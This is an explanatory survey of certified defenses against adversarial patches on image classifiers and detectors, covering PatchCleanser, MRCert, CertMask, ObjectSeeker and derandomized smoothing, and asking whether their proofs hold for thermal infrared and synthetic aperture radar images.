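# Certified patch defenses for thermal infrared and radar imagery

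## What a patch certificate promises, and what thermal and radar images record

A certified patch defense protects an image-recognition model and comes with a mathematical proof that the model's answer on an image will stay the same as long as an attacker alters only a small region of that image. Computer scientists built these defenses for ordinary photographs, in response to attacks such as stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Recognition models also run on thermal images, which record the heat that people and vehicles give off, and on radar images, which record the echoes of the radar's own transmissions. This raises the question of whether a proof made for photographs also holds for those images.

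The proofs treat an image as an array of numbers, and they don't depend on whether those numbers record visible light, heat or radar echoes. The difficulty lies in their assumption about which of those numbers an attacker can change.

### Patches, threat models and proofs

An adversarial patch is a confined pattern that an attacker places in a scene or an image to make a model give a wrong answer. Much of the earlier research on attacks let the attacker change every pixel slightly. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) considered this unrealistic for physical attacks, since an attacker using stickers or paint can change only part of the image, but can change that part as much as they like.

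A threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, set out the one that most certified patch defenses share. The attacker picks one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and fills it with any pixel values at all, with full knowledge of the model and its defense. In symbols, let x be the clean image, z any other image, and r a grid that holds 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The attacked image is then

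x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The set A(x) contains every x′ that some permitted r and some z can produce. Proofs usually take square patches, which is less restrictive than it sounds: as Chiang and colleagues point out, a guarantee against a square also covers any shape that fits inside it.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model changes the model's answer on a given image. For a model M and an image x with correct label y, it establishes that M(x′) = M(x) = y for every x′ in A(x). A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only about 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph, but it can be placed in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and in each position it holds 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each. Nobody can try all those patterns, so a certificate needs an argument that covers them all at once.

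The alternative is an empirical defense, which is supported only by the attacks it has survived so far. Chiang and colleagues showed that this evidence can be weak. They tested two defenses that clean up a photograph before the classifier receives it. Digital watermarking masks areas where the classifier's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Against a standard attack that ignored the clean-up step, both defenses performed about as well as their inventors had reported. They then made the attack account for that step while optimising the patch. The attack was otherwise weak, since it could place patches only in the corners of the image.

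| Patch size in pixels | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack allows for it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The percentages are the accuracy that remained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The smallest of these patches covers about 2% of the image.

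Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a better attack may find failures that this one missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because no attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below it. True robustness can be higher, since the proof may fail for some images that are in fact safe.

Infrared research has a small example of the upper bound moving. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a paper on patches against infrared detectors, reports an attack that succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended detector. Retraining the detector on attacked images cut this to 28%, but re-optimising the attack against the retrained detector raised it to 37%. Digital watermarking was less effective, with the attack still succeeding 66% of the time. Retraining clearly helped, but 37% is only what one re-optimised attack achieved, and another may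 do better.

### Guaranteed answers and guaranteed alarms

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines the two strengths of certificate, recovery and detection. Certified recovery guarantees that the defended model returns the same label for every x′ in A(x) as for the clean image. Certified detection guarantees that the defense raises a warning for every x′ in A(x) that would change the label. Detection is the weaker guarantee because, after a warning, the operator knows that something is wrong but not what the image shows.

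Under the weaker guarantee, an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose and force the model to abstain every time, as Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues note in their survey, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023). In surveillance, that may be enough for someone who only wants a vehicle to go unidentified. Recovery is harder to prove, but on photographs it now requires little loss of accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (2021), the standard example, certifies an image if the classifier still answers correctly under every pair of masks from a suitable set. The survey reports that this method lowers accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs by about one percentage point.

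Researchers report such results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model answers correctly and that a certificate covers. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images answered correctly, because a certificate for a wrong answer doesn't count. Benchmark testers have the clean image and its true label, while an operator in the field has only the sensor's image, which may already contain a patch.

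Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this difference matters for the usual masking defenses. If a patch changes the undefended classifier's answer on an image that was certified when clean, the patched version cannot be certified. The defense still recovers the right label, but the operator cannot confirm this from the patched image. Their defense, MRCert, can certify some patched inputs, and it reaches 35.1% on a measure that counts this ability, on ImageNet with patches 16 pixels wide. For most existing defenses, then, certified accuracy describes how often protection held on a test set, but it does not tell an operator whether a particular image is protected.

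The above applies to classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector locates and labels each object in a larger scene, so its certificates apply to individual objects and are scored by certified recall, the share of objects certified. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first provable defense for detectors, against patches that make the model miss an object. Its successor, *ObjectSeeker* (2022), certifies an object only if the check passes for every permitted patch region.

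Radar recognition needs both a detector and a classifier. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which the detector finds candidate targets in a wide scene and the classifier then identifies them. A certificate for the classifier would not protect against the detector missing a ship.

### How a thermal camera and a radar form a picture

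A thermal camera records radiation that the scene emits, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, whereas an ordinary camera records reflected light. *AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on infrared patches, explains this emission using the Stefan-Boltzmann law. By that law, a surface at absolute temperature T radiates a total power per unit area of εσT⁴, where σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's radiation to that of an ideal radiator at the same temperature.

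A thermal reading therefore depends on both a surface's temperature and its emissivity. For example, if two surfaces both have an emissivity of 0.95, one at 310 kelvin (37 °C) radiates (310/300)⁴ ≈ 1.14 times as much as one at 300 kelvin (27 °C). If the warmer surface's emissivity were lowered to 0.83, it would radiate about the same total as the cooler one without changing temperature. This calculation leaves out the heat from the surroundings that a less emissive surface reflects. An attacker can thus change a thermal image by heating or cooling an object, or by covering it with a material of different emissivity.

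The model usually receives a processed version of those readings. Raw heat measurements span a wide range, but the part of interest may cover only a few degrees, so the camera applies gain control, which automatically maps the readings to display levels using statistics of the whole scene. A pedestrian's grey level can therefore depend on what else is in view.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) differs from photography more than thermal imaging does. It combines echoes received along a flight path into a fine-grained image. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radar transmits signals toward the scene, records the echoes, and processes them coherently as the platform moves. Coherent processing tracks each echo's phase, which is its position within the wave cycle, as well as its strength. Each recording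 contains echoes from the whole illuminated area, and later computation separates them into pixels.

Radar echoes have phase, so echoes from several reflecting parts inside one pixel add as waves. Two echoes of equal strength double the amplitude if they arrive in step and cancel if exactly out of step. Over a rough surface with many small reflectors, this produces speckle, a grain inherent in the measurement. Image formation also produces weaker copies of a very bright point, called sidelobes, in other pixels.

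Because of the viewing geometry, a tall object in a radar image can appear displaced toward the radar, an effect called layover, and it casts a shadow where no echo returns. Zhou and colleagues report in their radar survey that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a target return the strongest echoes. They conclude that computer vision methods do not always transfer to SAR without adaptation.

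### The argument for carrying a certificate over

Searches in late 2026 found no published test of a patch certificate on thermal infrared or SAR images. CrossCert was tested on ImageNet and two sets of tiny photographs, and DetectorGuard on three collections of photographs of everyday and street scenes. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) notes that work on patch defenses had concentrated on colour images and paid little attention to infrared. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, list certified defenses suited to SAR as future work. Brignac and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an image, on 500 radar images of vehicles. Randomized smoothing can support guarantees against small changes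 spread over the whole image, but they report accuracy under particular attacks instead.

Without experiments, the case for using a certificate on these sensors rests on an argument with three premises:

- Locality: the attacker's action changes only the pixels of a bounded region in the image the model receives.
- Size: that region, or each of a known number of regions, is no larger than a stated limit.
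- Visibility: the model can still recognise the object when the defense has hidden part of the image.

If all three are true, the certificate holds and the defense can issue it often enough to be useful.

In a photograph, it is nearly obvious that a sticker on a stop sign changes only the pixels it covers. The assumption that the patch is small is less secure. Xiang and colleagues point out in their survey that most defenses certify a single small patch, of perhaps 2% of the pixels, while a real attacker might use several, and a patch grows in the image as a car drives toward it. In thermal and radar images, locality is also doubtful, because a patch may affect pixels it doesn't cover. A hot object may shift a thermal camera's gain control and so change the grey level of pixels far from the object, and a strong reflector may leave sidelobes across a radar image.

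Together, the locality and size premises mean that the attacked image lies in A(x). The proof covers only images in A(x), so if either premise fails, the guarantee does not apply to that attack, even though the attack may not succeed. Shifting the whole background by one grey level would not change most classifiers' answers, but it would put the image outside A(x) and leave the operator with only an empirical defense.

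One fix is to enlarge the permitted region until it contains everything the attacker can affect. This makes the proof valid again, but the defense must then hide more of the image or discount more of its evidence, which leaves the model less to use. If an attacker can rewrite every pixel, A(x) contains every possible image, and only a model that always gives the same answer could be certified.

The certification procedure tests the model on partly masked versions of each image before issuing a certificate. If a thermal silhouette becomes unrecognisable once a mask covers the torso, the test fails and the image gets no certificate. Such failures of visibility don't invalidate the certificates that are issued, but they may leave so few that the defense is worthless in practice.

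Visibility is also easier to check than locality or size. Anyone with a set of clean thermal or radar images can run the certification procedure on them, and a failure of visibility will show up as low certified accuracy. Failures of locality or size won't show up this way, because certified accuracy is computed from clean images alone, with A(x) assumed to be correct. A defense could score 60% certified accuracy on radar images even if every real reflector disturbed pixels outside the permitted region. Testing those two premises requires measuring what heat sources, reflectors and jammers do to the image the model receives.

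## How masking certificates work

A masking defense covers different parts of an image in turn and compares the classifier's answers. If one mask hides the whole patch, the classifier receives no attacked pixels and will probably answer correctly. However, the defender doesn't know which mask that is, and an attacker who knows the defense can design a patch that makes the classifier give the same wrong answer for the other masked images. *PatchCleanser* addresses this with a second round of masking, and later defenses such as PatchCURE and MRCert build on its proof.

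### Two rounds of masking

The defense uses a fixed set of masks, each of which sets a block of pixels to zero. Wherever the attacker places an allowed patch, at least one mask must cover it completely.

In the first round, the defense applies one mask at a time and records the classifier's label for each masked image. For a clean photograph of a dog, the labels are usually all "dog", and the defense returns that label without a second round. For an attacked photograph, most of the labels might be "cat". The mask that covers the patch still yields "dog", and the attacker may also have caused another mask to yield "fox". The defense then has a majority label, "cat", and two minority labels.

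In the second round, the defense keeps each mask that produced a dissenting label in place and adds every mask in the set on top of it, one at a time. The "dog" mask already hides the patch, so the second masks only remove more of a clean image and the label should stay "dog". The "fox" mask leaves the patch exposed, but one of the second masks will cover it, and the label should change to "dog". The defense accepts a dissenting label only if no second mask changes it. If it accepts none, it returns the majority label.

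A condition on the clean image guarantees that this procedure returns the true label. Let F be the undefended classifier, x the clean image, y its true label and M the mask set, and write x ⊙ m for the image with mask m applied. The condition is

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

The two masks may be the same one, so every one-mask answer must be correct as well.

Now let x′ be any attacked version of x, and let m\* be a mask that covers the patch. Since m\* replaces all the attacked pixels with zeros, x′ ⊙ m\* and x ⊙ m\* are the same image. The classifier gives the same answer to both, and by the condition that answer is y. The defense can return a label at three points, and at none of them can the label be wrong:

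- The masked images in the first round can't all agree on a wrong label, because the one under m\* gives y.
- A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because m\* is one of the second masks. Adding it removes the patch, and the answer becomes y.
- If the majority label were wrong, y would be a dissenting label with m\* as its mask. Every second mask would leave that answer at y, so the defense would have accepted y before falling back on the majority.

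Certifying an image therefore means running the classifier with every pair of masks applied and comparing the answers with the true label, which doesn't require an actual attack. *PatchCleanser* also tests real attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The defended model kept 77.2% accuracy under a moderate attack and 69.9% under a stronger one that tried more patch positions. The certified accuracy, which is the lower bound on accuracy under attack, was 63.6%.

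The proof needs the locality premise because it depends on x′ ⊙ m\* and x ⊙ m\* being identical. If the attack also changed pixels outside the mask, the two masked images would differ. The proof holds for any fixed value that the masks write into the image. The choice of value can still affect the classifier, since zero means black in a photograph and no echo in a radar image.

### How large the masks must be

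Trying a mask at each of the 37,249 positions that a 32-pixel patch can take on an ImageNet photograph would be far too slow. The defense uses fewer masks and makes them larger to close the gaps between them. Along one axis, let n be the side of the image, p the side of the patch and s the stride, the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks. The masks then need a side of

m = p + s − 1.

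To see why, take two neighbouring masks that start at pixels 0 and s. The first covers every patch that starts at pixel s − 1 or earlier. Any later patch starts at or after pixel s, where the second mask begins. The number of mask positions along the axis is (n − p + 1)/s, rounded up. In practice, the defender chooses the number of positions k that the available computing time allows, then sets the stride s to (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up.

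For ImageNet photographs, n = 224 and p = 32, and the standard setting is k = 6. The stride is 193/6 ≈ 32.2, rounded up to 33, which gives a mask side of 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last shifted to end at the edge of the image. Six positions on each axis make 36 masks. Certification must check 666 different images, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

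Each of these masks has four times the area of the patch and hides 8.2% of the image. A certificate against a patch on 2% of the pixels thus requires the classifier to recognise the object with up to 16.3% of the image hidden by two masks. If fewer masks are used, each must be larger. With k = 2, there are four masks of side 128, each hiding about a third of the image. *PatchCleanser* reports 44.3% certified accuracy with these four masks and 62.2% with 36, but classifying an image takes 79 milliseconds with four masks and 672 with 36, compared with 17 for the undefended classifier.

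Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy because the defender uses larger masks. On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch. Since the check depends only on the masks, a defender who prepares for 64 pixels gets the same 46.1% even if the real patch is 32 pixels wide. For a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image, certified accuracy falls to 20.5%, and two masks can hide nearly two thirds of the image. If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, the certificate is invalid because there may be no single mask that covers the patch.

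The shape of the patch also matters. A strip of 5 by 100 pixels has about the same area as a 22-pixel square, but masks designed for the square would not fully cover it. *PatchCleanser* covers every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels by combining masks for six shapes, from long horizontal strips to long vertical ones. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 68.2% against 1% squares and 49.8% against all these rectangles.

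Two separate patches are even harder to certify against. The mask set must then contain pairs of masks, and certification must check every combination of four. With 36 basic masks, that would require checking 66,711 different masked images instead of 666. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square, although the attacker controls the same number of pixels.

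### Accuracy on photographs

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but its best results came from a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into blocks and relates them to one another. On ImageNet, the defense lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 84.8% to about 84%. Certified accuracy was 66.4% against a patch covering 1% of the pixels, 62.1% against 2% and 59.0% against 3%.

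These averages combine very different results for different objects. Certified accuracy was 100% for hamsters and 4% for screens. Larger objects generally did better because a patch or mask can completely cover a small one. This is also a concern for distant people and vehicles in thermal images.

The classifier's training also strongly affects how many images can be certified. A technique called Cutout blanks out random squares in the training images so that the classifier learns to manage without them. Its effect is most striking on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. An ordinarily trained ResNet, an older type of image network, read 96.6% of the clean digits correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 0.9% of them against a 2.4% patch. With Cutout, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 96.9%, while certified accuracy rose to 65.3%. High clean accuracy is therefore poor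 evidence for the visibility premise. Certification may have been so difficult without Cutout because a mask over part of a digit can remove the stroke that distinguishes it from another digit.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation. PatchCURE applies the masks to features inside the network instead of to pixels. Its early layers analyse small areas of the image separately, so a patch can corrupt only a bounded block of features, and these layers need to run only once per image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masking. It places the masks so that a fixed number of them (six in the main experiments) cover any allowed patch. If the predicted labels differ across the masked images, the defense returns the label that appears exactly six times, because the six images in which the patch is covered should all receive the true label. If there is no such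 label, it returns the majority label.

| Defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 99.4% | 93.7% | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

All three rows report results for vision transformers. ImageNette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes. The patch covers 2% of the pixels, except in the CIFAR-10 results for PatchCleanser and CertMask, where it covers 2.4%. The PatchCURE figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who re-ran one PatchCURE configuration for comparison with MRCert.

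CertMask appears to be well ahead, partly because it applies its masks one at a time. Against the 2% patch, each mask is 48 pixels on a side, so the classifier never loses more than 4.6% of the image. But its certified figures may not mean the same thing as the others, because Lyu and colleagues' four theorems concern where to place the masks, and none of them shows that the vote returns the true label.

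Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give "dog". If an attacker could make six of the other masked images come out as "fox" and the rest as "cat", then "dog" and "fox" would each have exactly six votes, and the rule doesn't determine which one to return. It is unclear whether a real patch could do this, but a recovery certificate has to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round does.

If every one-mask answer on the clean image is correct, the defense has the weaker guarantee of detection, because any patch that changes the undefended answer will cause a disagreement. Minority Reports, an earlier defense, offers this guarantee, and *PatchCleanser* lists that defense's certified accuracy as 74.3% on ImageNet against a 2% patch. CertMask's figure is close, at 75.5%, and it is safer to treat that figure as certified detection until someone proves the voting rule.

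It is also unclear how much computation CertMask saves. With N masks, CertMask always needs N predictions, while PatchCleanser needs up to N², but CertMask uses many more masks. By the formula of Lyu and colleagues, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and so 1,176 predictions per image. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs only 36 predictions when the first round agrees, as it usually does on clean images, and 1,296 at worst. Lyu and colleagues express the saving as a growth rate and give no measured running times. *PatchCleanser* also includes a faster variant that needs at most 71 predictions with 36 masks. It has the same proof condition and certified accuracy, and slightly lower clean accuracy.

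### Masking for detectors

A detector has to find several objects in one scene, and a mask that removes the patch may also hide one of them. *ObjectSeeker* addresses this by using many masks, so that different masks can reveal different objects. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it hides everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. If a line doesn't cross the patch, hiding the side that contains the patch removes it completely, whatever its size or shape. With ten lines in each direction, the detector would run on 40 masked images as well as the original.

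The half-images often produce several boxes for the same object. The defense discards those that duplicate a box found on the original image and merges the rest. In the paper's illustration, a clean scene with a motorbike produces one box on the original and eight on half-images, and the defense keeps only the box from the original. When a patch hides the motorbike from the detector, the original produces no box, but three half-images still do, and the defense merges their boxes into its output.

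An object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, the defense outputs a box with the correct class that overlaps more than a chosen fraction of the object. This protects against hiding the object, but an attacker might still create false boxes elsewhere or cause a box that covers only part of the object. The defense can run without knowing the patch size, but a certificate always refers to a stated size.

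*ObjectSeeker* treats patches far from the object, close to it and over it as separate threat models. An earlier defense, DetectorGuard, certified about 30% of objects in the VOC photo collection and about 10% in the larger COCO collection, even when the attacker was limited to a single 1% patch far from the object. ObjectSeeker raised certified recall by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points over DetectorGuard across its experiments, while performance on clean images dropped by about 1%.

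Infrared attackers usually put their pattern on the person or vehicle itself, which is the worst location for this defense. If the patch and the object's box don't overlap, a vertical or horizontal line can always separate them. When the patch is far from the object, one of the defense's lines usually falls in the gap, and the half-image on the object's side shows the whole object without the patch. A nearby patch may leave a gap too narrow for any of these lines, in which case the nearest usable line cuts off part of the object.

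When the patch is on the object, any half-image that excludes the patch also excludes part of the object. For example, if a square patch 20 pixels wide lies along one edge of a square object 100 pixels wide, a half-image without the patch can still show up to 80% of the object. If the patch is in the centre, no half-image without it can show more than 40%, even though the patch covers only 4% of the object. By this arithmetic, a pattern in the middle of a pedestrian's torso would be much harder to certify against than the same pattern on a wall behind the pedestrian.

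### Certifying an image received in use

An operator can run the two-mask check on a received image x̂ by using the classifier's own answer F(x̂) in place of the unknown true label. Zhou and colleagues prove that successfully attacked images fail this check. Suppose the clean image x passed the check, and let m\* again be a mask that covers the patch. Then F(x̂ ⊙ m\*) = F(x ⊙ m\*) = F(x). The attack changed the answer, so F(x̂) differs from F(x), and at least one masked answer must disagree with the unmasked one. An unpatched but difficult image would also fail the check.

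The MRCert defense uses the fact that a clean image x and its attacked version x̂ differ only inside the patch region. An attacker could therefore turn x̂ back into x by changing that same region, so x belongs to A(x̂), the set of images an attacker could make from x̂. If the defended model gives the same answer for every image in A(x̂), that must also be its answer for x. However, A(x̂) also contains images with a second patch elsewhere, so the defense has to withstand two patches relative to the clean image.

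MRCert first checks whether any pair of masks changes the classifier's answer. If none does, it returns that answer, and certifies it if no set of three masks changes it either. If some pair does change the answer, MRCert looks for a single mask under which the classifier's answer stays the same when any two more masks are added. Such a mask has probably covered a patch. MRCert returns the answer under that mask, and certifies it if adding any three more masks doesn't change it. If it finds no such mask, it looks for a pair that could have covered two patches, but it doesn't certify any label it returns at that stage.

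The certificate proves that the returned label is the one the defense would give for the clean image, but that label may be wrong. If the classifier would mistake an unpatched truck for a bus, MRCert may certify "bus". The proof also assumes that every received image is clean except for at most one patch of limited size. An attack on a thermal or radar sensor that changed pixels outside the patch would break this assumption, and MRCert could then issue a certificate even though its proof no longer holds. This failure would be more serious than an overoptimistic benchmark score, because the operator might act on the certificate.

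For some clean images, no combination of four masks changes the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that MRCert will certify any image that meets this stricter condition, along with every patched version of it. They also attacked 500 photographs from each collection and measured how often the defense recovered and certified the true label.

| Photographs and patch side | Certified when clean | Certified when clean and under any allowed patch | Certified after a successful attack |
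|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 57.8% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 39.5% | 15.6% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 95.7% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 89.6% | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 86.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 67.4% | 28.2% | 46.6% |

The last column counts only photographs that the undefended classifier got wrong after the attack. These tend to be harder, so the figure can be lower than the guarantee for the whole test set.

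PatchCURE certified none of these successfully attacked photographs, as the proof predicts. But across all the attacked ImageNet photographs with 32-pixel patches, it returned the right label for 62.2%, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. An operator who chooses MRCert accepts more errors in return for knowing which answers the patch can't have changed. Defenses that vote over image fragments can also certify patched images, but the one Zhou and colleagues tested classified only 71.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.

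## How ablation certificates work

An ablation defense classifies small fragments of an image one at a time, with the rest hidden, and takes a vote over the resulting labels. A patch can alter only the fragments it touches, so if the winning label has a large enough lead, no patch of the stated size can change the result. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts the votes of every possible fragment of a given shape. Later papers call this derandomized smoothing because earlier defenses of this kind estimated the vote from a random sample.

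### Counting the fragments a patch can touch

The fragments are either square blocks or bands, which are columns or rows that span the whole image. A block of side b starts at every pixel and continues on the opposite side if it runs over the edge, so an image of w by h pixels has w × h blocks.

Suppose a patch of side p covers pixels j to j + p − 1 along one axis. A block that starts at pixel i covers pixels i to i + b − 1. The two overlap only if i lies between j − b + 1 and j + p − 1, which leaves p + b − 1 starting positions. The same count applies to the other axis, so the patch touches at most

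T = (p + b − 1)²

blocks. A column spans the full height of the image, so only its horizontal position matters and T = p + b − 1.

Fragments that the patch doesn't touch are identical to those of the clean image, so their votes don't change. In the worst case, every touched fragment had voted for the winner and the attacker switches its vote to the runner-up. Each switch shortens the winner's lead by two, so the prediction is certified if the lead is more than 2T, where T is the maximum number of fragments the patch can touch. A fixed order of labels settles ties, so a lead of exactly 2T is also enough if the winner comes first in that order.

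For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and has 32 columns of width 4. A 5-by-5 patch touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 16 votes. If 24 columns vote "ship", 6 vote "truck" and 2 vote "plane", the lead is 18 and the image gets a certificate. Even if a patch turned eight "ship" votes into "truck" votes, "ship" would still win by 16 to 14. If the clean vote were 22 to 7, the same attack could make it 14 to 15, so the image would get no certificate.

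This rule is stricter than necessary, because some of the columns the patch touches may not have voted "ship" before the attack. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) checks each patch position separately and counts only the votes that the patch can't reach. At each position, the lead among those votes must exceed the number of touched fragments, since the attacker can give the runner-up at most that many new votes.

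In the 22-to-7 example, suppose the patch touches six columns that voted "ship" and two that voted "truck". The untouched columns favour "ship" by 16 to 5, so even if all eight touched columns voted "truck", "ship" would still win by 16 to 13. The image gets a certificate if "ship" wins this worst case at every patch position. On CIFAR-10, this tighter check raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points with no change to the model.

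### Choosing the fragments

Small blocks limit the patch's influence best. With blocks of side 4, the 5-by-5 patch touches 64 of 1,024 fragments, or 6%, compared with 25% of the columns. But Levine and Feizi got higher certified accuracy with columns. This is partly because a column of width 4 shows the classifier 128 pixels, while a block of side 4 shows only 16. The number of pixels doesn't fully explain the difference, because on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier was more accurate on columns than on blocks that showed slightly more pixels.

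However, columns work badly against wide, flat patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has about the same area as the 5-by-5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 columns. The lead would have to exceed 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 columns. Metzen and Yatsura found that such patches reduce the certified accuracy of column voting on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. Their defense, BagCert, kept at least 40% certified accuracy against 24-pixel rectangles of every shape they tried.

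BagCert gets its votes from a network in which each output depends on only a small square of the image, 7 by 7 pixels in the strongest CIFAR-10 model. One pass over the image produces the votes for all the squares. BagCert certified 10,000 test photographs in 43 seconds. Derandomized smoothing took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 seconds with columns.

The classifier also has to distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones. Levine and Feizi use an encoding from their earlier work, which represents a grey level s between 0 and 1 as the pair (s, 1 − s). They encode a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no grey level can produce. PatchCleanser, by contrast, sets masked pixels to zero, which could also be a real reading.

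Some fragments contain nothing useful. Many columns of an MNIST image are completely black, and a classifier forced to choose a label for them would vote arbitrarily. Levine and Feizi therefore let it abstain if no label scores above a threshold, or vote for several labels if several do. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 57.4% to 58.1%, possibly because almost every strip of a natural photograph contains some information. A radar image of a small target on an empty background is probably more like MNIST.

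### Vision transformers

On CIFAR-10, derandomized smoothing reached 57.6% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The earlier certified defense of Chiang and colleagues had reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Derandomized smoothing did much worse on ImageNet, with 13.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels and 44.6% clean accuracy.

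Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the voting procedure and replaced the classifier. Previous versions used convolutional networks, which process the hidden area along with the visible strip. These networks combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer, so they need several layers to relate distant parts of the strip. A vision transformer can relate any two of its image blocks, called tokens, in every layer. It can also leave out tokens that are completely hidden, so it doesn't have to interpret filled-in values there. If tokens are 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 196 of them, and a column 19 pixels wide touches at most 42.

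With the same columns and networks of similar size, switching to a transformer raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.3% to 31.6% for a medium-sized pair of networks, and from 28.1% to 38.3% for a larger pair. Salman and colleagues attribute this gain to the way transformers relate distant tokens. They report that leaving out hidden tokens barely changed the transformer's accuracy on columns, so that doesn't explain the gain.

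The main benefit of leaving out tokens is speed. The larger convolutional network took 694.5 seconds to process 1,024 photographs, and the transformer took 31.5. Using only every tenth column reduced the transformer's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy only slightly, to 36.9%. The same transformer without a defense took about one second.

Salman and colleagues also increased the column width from 19 to 37 pixels, which raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% while certified accuracy stayed at about 38%. A 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 narrow columns but 68 of the wide ones, so the vote bound requires a lead of more than 136 votes instead of more than 100. The wider columns must have produced larger leads to make up for this.

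Ablation defenses have improved much less since then. Zhou and colleagues also compare MRCert with two further ablation defenses, ViP (2022) and VOT (2024).

| Ablation defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing with columns (2020) | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| BagCert (2021) | 45.3% | 22.9% |
| Smoothed vision transformer (2022) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP (2022) | 70.8% | 41.4% |
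| VOT (2024) | 71.4% | 41.2% |

The patch covers about 2% of the pixels in every row of this 2026 comparison. The highest certified figure in the comparison is four years old, and the masking defense PatchCURE exceeds it by 12 points, with about ten points more clean accuracy. PatchCURE's lead is six points on ImageNette, where VOT certified 87.6% with 32-pixel patches, and 12 points on CIFAR-10, where VOT certified 68.6%.

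### Scattered pixels

Before turning to patches, Levine and Feizi considered an attacker who can alter any r pixels of an image (*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, 2019). Their defense, randomized ablation, keeps k of the image's d pixels at random, hides the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

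The certificate depends on how often a random selection includes an altered pixel. Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. Of these selections, C(d − r, k) avoid all the altered pixels, so the chance of including at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

Randomized ablation classifies an image many times, each time using only k of its d pixels, chosen at random, and returns the label with the most votes. If an attack alters r pixels, the probability that a random selection includes at least one of them is Δ, which is roughly kr/d when kr is small compared with d. Selections that avoid the altered pixels are the same before and after the attack, so their votes don't change. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most Δ, and a label with a share above 0.5 + Δ keeps its majority.

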